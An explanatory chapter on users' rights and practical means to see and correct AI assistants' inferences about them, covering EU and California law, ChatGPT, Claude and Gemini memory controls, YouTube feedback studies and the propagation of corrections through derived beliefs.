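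This doesn't fully answer the objection, because people can also misjudge how strict a rule they will need. A designer could cap the wait at, say, a month, and exempt emergencies. If the user says she never set the limit, the assistant should show her the message it came from. If there is no such message, the limit was the system's mistake, and she shouldn't have to wait.

Most limits that prove too strict do little more than irritate the user, because she can get around them. If her assistant won't discuss wine, she can still walk to a shop. A strict limit can do more harm when the assistant controls more of her life. If the assistant pays her bills and does all her shopping, a spending limit she set in a frugal month could leave her unable to buy a plane ticket to see a dying parent. It would be cruel to make her wait to lift that limit, even if the same waiting period was sensible for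 wine.

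## Can users see and correct what is believed about them?

A user who wants to lift an old spending limit knows that she set one, but she may never find out if her assistant has concluded from her messages that she is bad with money. Whether she can find and change such a belief depends on the law where she lives and the controls the company gives her.

### What European law gives users

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information relating to an identifiable person. Organisations must keep this information accurate and, where necessary, up to date, even if nobody complains. People can ask for a copy of their data, have inaccurate data corrected without undue delay and, in some circumstances, have data erased. While an organisation checks a disputed entry, the person can demand that it store the entry but stop using it. An assistant could comply by treating the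 belief as unknown until the dispute is resolved, much as CUPMEM does with beliefs that new evidence has undermined.

These rights don't obviously extend to an organisation's conclusions about someone. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, considered this in the case of Peter Nowak, an Irish trainee accountant who had failed the same open-book exam four times. In 2010 he asked the institute that set the exam for all his personal data. It sent him 17 documents but withheld his exam script, saying it was not personal data. Ireland's data protection commissioner agreed with the institute.

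In *Peter Nowak v Data Protection Commissioner* (2017), the CJEU held that personal data includes opinions and assessments as well as facts, as long as their content, purpose or effect links them to a particular person. An examiner's comments qualify because they record a judgement of the candidate and may affect his career. The court applied the law that preceded the GDPR, but the GDPR defines personal data in essentially the same way. By this reasoning, if an assistant writes "is anxious about money" in a user model, that note is personal data, even if the user has never said so.

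Correcting an opinion is harder than seeing it. The CJEU judges accuracy by the purpose for which an organisation collected the data. Nowak's exam was meant to test what he knew on the day, and his wrong answers were accurate evidence of that, so he had no right to correct them afterwards. He could have demanded a correction if the institute had mixed up his script with another candidate's, lost part of it, or recorded a comment that did not reflect the examiner's view.

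The entry "is anxious about money" seems inaccurate if the user isn't anxious about money, because the assistant uses it as a fact about her when it plans her holiday. A company could cite the last example and argue that the entry accurately records what its model concluded, just as a comment records what an examiner concluded. That argument seems weaker, because an examiner's comment exists to record an evaluation. The court has yet to rule on a case like this.

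The purpose for keeping data also affects when a person can have it erased. The court said that an exam candidate might be entitled to have his script and the examiner's comments destroyed once nobody could still challenge the result. An assistant's maker, however, can say that it needs a user's data for as long as she keeps her account.

### Why inferences get less protection

In the 2019 law article *A Right to Reasonable Inferences*, Wachter and Mittelstadt call inferences "economy class" personal data because every right over personal data is weaker when applied to inferences. A company may be able to withhold an inference if disclosing it would reveal a trade secret. Some legal commentators think the money a company spent producing an inference can outweigh a request to delete it. Wachter and Mittelstadt reply that nearly all commercial data costs money to produce, so this exception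 would make the right to deletion meaningless in practice.

Correction has a different weakness because it assumes that somebody can check the entry. A company that has guessed a customer's income can ask her whether the guess is right. It can't check "high-risk borrower" in the same way, because that is a judgement, or "will apply for a mortgage within two years", because that is a prediction. EU privacy regulators take a more generous view, and say that a patient whose profile predicts heart disease should be able to add information to it even though nobody can yet prove the prediction wrong. Much of a user model is easier to correct because it covers things the user knows about herself, such as whether she likes golf.

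Wachter and Mittelstadt propose a new right covering "high-risk inferences", which invade privacy, damage someone's reputation, or are hard to verify but used for important decisions. Before drawing such an inference, a company would have to explain why the data is an acceptable basis for it, why the inference is relevant to the purpose, and whether the data and method are accurate and statistically reliable. The person could challenge the inference afterwards.

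Suppose a company wanted its assistant to infer pregnancy from questions about soft cheese. Under the proposal, the company would first have to defend using recipe questions for this purpose and show how often the guess was right, instead of leaving the user to find the inference and object. The company would probably fail to show that the inference was relevant, because the assistant can warn about unpasteurised cheese without deciding who is pregnant.

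The proposal suits a lender that calculates one score per applicant better than an assistant that may draw dozens of conclusions in a conversation. A company could realistically justify only general kinds of inference, such as "health conditions from shopping questions", rather than each conclusion, and a ban on one kind would work only if the model followed it. Wachter and Mittelstadt also accept that the right must be balanced against trade secrets, free expression and the freedom to run a business.

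The court has since somewhat limited companies' ability to withhold information as a trade secret. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided in February 2025, a woman had been unable to get a mobile phone contract because of an automated credit check. The court held that a company can't refuse to explain such a decision just by claiming a trade secret. The company has to give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which weighs both sides' interests. But the ruling concerns automated decisions with serious effects, and few of an assistant's replies would count.

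The law may soon change again. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that would have narrowed the definition of personal data. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the member states rejected that change when they agreed their position in October 2026. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that the European Parliament should settle its position in February, after which the three institutions can negotiate. The existing rights remain in force until they finish.

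The Commission also wants to let organisations refuse access requests that people make for reasons other than protecting their data. People often have other reasons, and Uber drivers, for example, have used access requests to defend their rights as workers. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) describes their case and reports a study by the European Trade Union Institute, which concluded that the proposal would weaken the data rights of all workers in the EU. Under the proposal, a user who wanted her assistant's records for a dispute with her landlord might also be refused.

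### What proof an authority may demand

The right to correct a record means little if the organisation can ask for proof that nobody could reasonably provide. The leading case on this is Deldits, which the CJEU decided in March 2025, and the court's *GDPR and transgender identity* (2025) sets out the facts. An Iranian known as VP obtained refugee status in Hungary in 2014 because of a transgender identity. According to certificates VP submitted from specialists in psychiatry and gynaecology, VP was born female and had a male gender identity. The Hungarian authorities accepted this as grounds for asylum but entered VP in the asylum register as female.

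In 2022 VP asked the asylum authority to correct the entry, relying on the same certificates. The authority refused because VP had not proved they had undergone gender reassignment surgery. VP sued, and the Budapest High Court asked the CJEU whether the GDPR required a correction and whether the authority could insist on proof of surgery.

On the first question, the CJEU applied the test from Nowak and looked at the register's purpose. If Hungary recorded gender to identify people, the entry would appear to refer to the gender VP lived in, not the one assigned at birth. The CJEU left the Budapest court to verify this. The Budapest court had explained that Hungarian law has no procedure for recognising a transgender identity, but the CJEU held that a state can't use a gap in its own law to limit the right to correction.

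On the second question, the court held that an authority may reasonably require "relevant and sufficient evidence" but may never make a correction depend on proof of surgery. According to *CJEU Case C-247/23 / Judgment*, a summary by the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights, one reason was that only legislation can restrict the right to correction, and the demand for surgery was an administrative practice. The court also found that the demand violated the core of the rights to bodily integrity and private life, and that it was unnecessary because a medical certificate, including a psychiatric diagnosis, could be enough to keep the register reliable.

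Under Deldits, an organisation can therefore require a person to show that an entry is wrong, but the evidence it can ask for is limited. The case was about a public register, but the right to correction applies to companies too. An adult whom OpenAI has classified as a teenager might argue that a live selfie or a government ID is more than the company can reasonably require, and OpenAI might reply that weaker evidence would let teenagers pass as adults.

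A later Hungarian case shows how an organisation can avoid the question of proof. A transgender woman cited Deldits when she asked for her entry in Hungary's register of personal data and addresses to be changed from "male" to "female". According to *Clash between gender data vs Hungarian personal data register* (Szabó, 2026), the supreme court refused because that register copies the entry from the birth register, which records sex at birth. The copy matched the original, so the court found no inaccuracy.

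Szabó, who advised the woman's lawyer, argues that the court misread Deldits. The birth register records a past event, but officials use the other register to identify people today, so an entry there is wrong if it doesn't fit the person in front of them. The same dispute could arise over a user model. An assistant's maker might defend the entry "works at a hospital" as a faithful summary of a chat from last year, while the user needs it to be true of her now.

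### California's test

California gives consumers a right to correct inaccurate personal information, and its law counts inferences as personal information if a business draws them to build a profile of someone. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026) require a business to consider "the totality of the circumstances" when a consumer disputes an entry, including what sort of information it is, how the business got it and what documents exist on either side. The business may refuse to correct the entry only if it finds the entry is more likely than not accurate.

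This is an evidence threshold of 0.5, and the consumer wins if the evidence is evenly balanced. Under Deldits, the person may have to show that the entry is wrong, so an evenly balanced case would probably leave it in place. But the GDPR also requires organisations to show that their data is accurate, so a company that had only guessed would struggle to defend an entry if the person plausibly denied it.

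The Californian test gives sensible results in two examples with made-up figures. Suppose an assistant is 80% sure that a user plays golf, and she says that she doesn't. If people deny a false belief like this 95% of the time and a true one 5% of the time, her denial reduces the probability to 17%, so the company must correct the entry. Now suppose that ChatGPT is 80% sure that a user is under 18, and he says he is an adult. If 95% of wrongly classified adults would say this, but 60% of teenagers would too, the probability falls only to 72%, and OpenAI could refuse to take his word for it.

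The rules also vary with the stakes, much like the graduated policy. A business may ask for more documents if the information is essential to its operations, and should consider asking for fewer if the information harms the consumer. It may require documents only when they are needed to rebut its own documents. It is doubtful whether a prediction from someone's typing habits counts as a document.

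A consumer's word may be enough by itself if the business has no supporting documents and got the information from somewhere else. On a plain reading, this would help a user correct a false entry from a data broker but not an inference, because the business that drew the inference is its source. For an inference, she would have to rely on the general test, where she could point out that the entry is a guess and describe how the business arrived at it.

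A business that refuses a correction has to explain why. For health information, the consumer can then add a statement of up to 250 words for each disputed item, much as Mr Collins recorded both the student's view and the system's. The business can ignore a repeated request for six months unless the consumer has new evidence. In California, as in Europe, the organisation that made the mistake judges the complaint first. A Californian who disagrees can complain to the agency but generally can't sue over the refusal herself.

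### What the assistants show

Most users will never send a legal request, so they depend on the settings page. In July 2025 Samir Ahmed, who led OpenAI's personalisation team, said the company wanted users to "feel like they're in control", according to Axios' *ChatGPT keeps having more memories of you* (2025). At the time, users could delete any saved memory or the chat behind it, or tell ChatGPT what to remember.

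OpenAI describes ChatGPT's current memory summary as a high-level view that may leave out details that are less relevant, unsuitable for a summary, or drawn from sources that ChatGPT doesn't display individually. A "Sources" list may also appear under a reply, showing the chats, files or emails that helped personalise it, but the list may not include every factor. A user who wonders why ChatGPT keeps recommending hostels might find an old chat about Lisbon in the list, but not ChatGPT's belief that she is short of money.

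California's rules set a higher standard for companies that want to answer access requests through a settings page. The page must fully disclose the information the consumer is entitled to. An incomplete summary can't meet that standard by itself, so a user who wants all of her data has to request it separately.

Some users preferred the old list. In *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, a post on OpenAI's forum, one of them complains that the summary "collapses many separate control points into a lossy, assistant-mediated interpretation". With saved memories, this user could find a wrong entry and fix it. Some users can switch back to the list, but they then lose the automatic updates.

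A user can also object to a belief that is true. The programmer Simon Willison told ChatGPT about his fondness for dogs in pelican costumes, and Axios reports that he doesn't want that detail to affect his prompts when he is working. He needs a way to limit when ChatGPT uses it, which a right to correct inaccurate data doesn't give him. ChatGPT's closest option is a project with its own separate memory.

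Deleting a belief from ChatGPT can take several steps, because the same information may be in a saved memory, the summary, other chats, uploaded files and connected email. Deleting a chat doesn't necessarily delete the memories ChatGPT saved from it, and the chat remains if the user deletes only the memory. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days. Disconnecting an email account stops ChatGPT from reading it but doesn't remove past conversations that used it.

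The most thorough option in the summary, "Delete and turn off memory", doesn't delete the user's chats. If she turns memory on again, ChatGPT may form new memories from them, including the one she wanted to remove. She can prevent this by deleting the chats, but she may want to keep them. She can also type a correction into the summary, though OpenAI doesn't say whether the correction will remain after every later rewrite.

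Claude and Gemini, described earlier, divide the work differently.

| Assistant | What the user can inspect | What can remain after she deletes a chat |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | An incomplete summary, and some of the sources for a reply | Saved memories from that chat, and the same information in other chats, files and apps |
| Claude | Short files on separate topics, which she can edit | Memories saved from that chat |
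| Gemini | Remembered facts by category, with a history of changes | The same information in other chats and connected apps |

Claude's files make it easiest to change one belief without affecting the rest. Gemini's history of changes shows when a belief appeared, but it doesn't include conclusions that Gemini draws only while answering a question. The user has to correct those as she sees them.

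### Do people use the controls, and do they work?

No one seems to have published how many people open or edit their assistant's memory. The closest evidence comes from social media. For *Facebook Algorithms and Personal Data* (2019), the Pew Research Center asked 963 American Facebook users to look at the page where Facebook listed the interests and traits it had assigned to them for advertising. Users could open this page themselves, but 74% had not known the list existed. After seeing it, 51% said they were uncomfortable that Facebook had compiled it.

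Of the Facebook users Pew surveyed, 59% said the categories described them very or somewhat accurately, and 27% said they did not. Facebook had assigned a political leaning to about half of the users, and 27% of that group said it was wrong. It had also assigned about a fifth of the users an "affinity" with a racial or ethnic group, and 37% of those said they felt no strong affinity with it. These figures suggest that inference is less accurate than the 88.5% Guo and colleagues found for Meta's displayed interests. But Pew asked about whole lists and sensitive traits, while Guo and colleagues asked about single interests that Meta had chosen to show.

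If few users check what an assistant believes about them, corrections can't make up for careless inference. For example, if only one user in five ever opened the memory page, and those users caught half of the errors about them, about nine errors in ten would remain. The users who don't look may also have the worst errors, since people who never notice a false belief's effects have no reason to check.

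The best evidence on whether controls work for the people who use them comes from YouTube, where two careful studies seem to contradict each other. In *Does This Button Work?* (2022), Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, reported on 22,722 volunteers who installed an extension that added a "stop recommending" button to YouTube videos. When a volunteer pressed the button, the extension sent YouTube one type of feedback, chosen at random for that person, or nothing if the person was in the control group. Mozilla used a model trained on human judgements to count how often YouTube later recommended similar videos.

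The controls had weak effects. "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43% of unwanted recommendations compared with the control group, and removing a video from the watch history prevented 29%. "Dislike" prevented 12% and "Not interested" 11%.

Alexander Liu, Siqi Wu and Paul Resnick got a very different result for YouTube's "Not interested" button in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2024). They used automated accounts, each of which watched videos on one topic until the topic filled its YouTube home page. Each account then repeatedly tried one way of removing the topic. "Not interested" worked best, removing 88% of the unwanted recommendations on average.

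The number of clicks could explain much of the gap. If each click removed 11% of the remaining unwanted recommendations, removing 88% would take 18 clicks. Neither study tested this, but a bot will press the button on every unwanted video, while a person may press it once and expect it to work. The bots also had short, uniform histories and stopped watching the topic once they started rejecting it. A real user may have years of viewing history and may still occasionally click on the kind of video she rejected, which signals to YouTube that she is interested.

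The studies also measured different things. Mozilla looked for videos similar to the rejected one, while Liu, Wu and Resnick counted home-page videos on the assigned topic. In their study, the suggestions beside a playing video hardly changed, so counting those too would have made the button look less effective. YouTube responded to Mozilla that its controls are not meant to filter out whole topics or viewpoints. YouTube can't tell from a click whether a user who rejects one video about knife crime wants no more like it or only disliked that one.

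Users can correct an assistant more precisely in words than with a button, for example by saying "Stop suggesting steakhouses, but burgers are fine." But an assistant can understand a correction and still not follow it, as Gemini's steakhouse recommendation and Lu and colleagues' test of retracted preferences showed.

People are poor judges of whether a control works. In *The Illusion of Control* (2018), Vaccaro, Huang and colleagues gave people settings for a social media feed and found that they were more satisfied when they had the settings, whether or not the settings did anything. Users could therefore tell a company that they feel in control even if its controls have no effect. Many people also don't know what controls they have. Liu, Wu and Resnick surveyed 300 American YouTube users and found that 44% had never heard of the "Not interested" control, but most of those who knew about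 it had used it.

### What a correction has to change

Suppose a user's father has diabetes. Over a few weeks she asks her assistant how to store insulin, which shoes suit numb feet and what to bake without sugar. The assistant concludes that she has diabetes. It then infers that she avoids sugar, notes in her profile that she manages a chronic illness, and starts suggesting travel insurance for people with medical conditions. She later finds "has diabetes" on the memory page and writes, "That's my father, not me."

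After changing that entry, the assistant also has to find everything it derived from it, which is harder and possible only if it recorded the reasons for each belief. In 1979 the computer scientist Jon Doyle built a program for this, called a truth maintenance system. It stored the reasons for each belief, and when a reason no longer held, it withdrew the beliefs that had no other support. Here the assistant should drop the chronic illness and the special insurance, but keep "avoids sugar" if she has separately said that she is cutting down. A model that rewrites the profile as continuous prose can easily lose these links, and the illness may remain in a sentence about why she prefers short walks.

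By the time a user corrects a mistaken health condition, the assistant may have put it on an insurance form or passed it to another app. The GDPR requires organisations to tell recipients of the data about the correction unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort, and California requires businesses to instruct their service providers to make the correction too. Both rules are hard to apply to a trained model. OpenAI may train on chats and remembered information from personal accounts if the user leaves the training setting on, and removing one person's data from a model afterwards is difficult.

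A user's correction must also change what the assistant later concludes from the same evidence. Suppose 5% of users have diabetes, and a user has asked four independent questions, each three times as likely to come from someone with diabetes as from someone without it. The probability that she has diabetes is then 81%. If she only deletes the entry, the old questions are still stored, and the system will reach 81% again the next time it rewrites her profile.

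Storing her denial as one more piece of evidence is better but not enough. If people are 20 times as likely to deny having diabetes when they don't have it, the probability that she has it falls to 18%. Two more questions about insulin would then raise it to 66%, even though she has already explained why she asks them. The assistant has to reinterpret the evidence by recording that the questions were about her father. Further questions about insulin will then barely affect its belief about her own health.

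The California Privacy Protection Agency requires businesses to ensure that corrected information stays corrected. For example, a company that gets regular updates from data brokers must not let a later update overwrite a correction. An assistant that rereads old chats every night faces much the same problem, except that the bad data comes from its own inferences. The agency also lets a business keep a record of a deletion request so that the deleted information doesn't come back.

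On request, a Californian business must show a user the information it now holds about her, so she can confirm that it made a correction. But the assistant's replies may still reflect the old belief even when the entry is right, so she should also ask for something that depends on the belief without mentioning it. For example, if she corrected an entry that said she was diabetic, she could ask for a birthday cake recipe a month later. If the recipe has no sugar, the assistant is still treating her as a diabetic.
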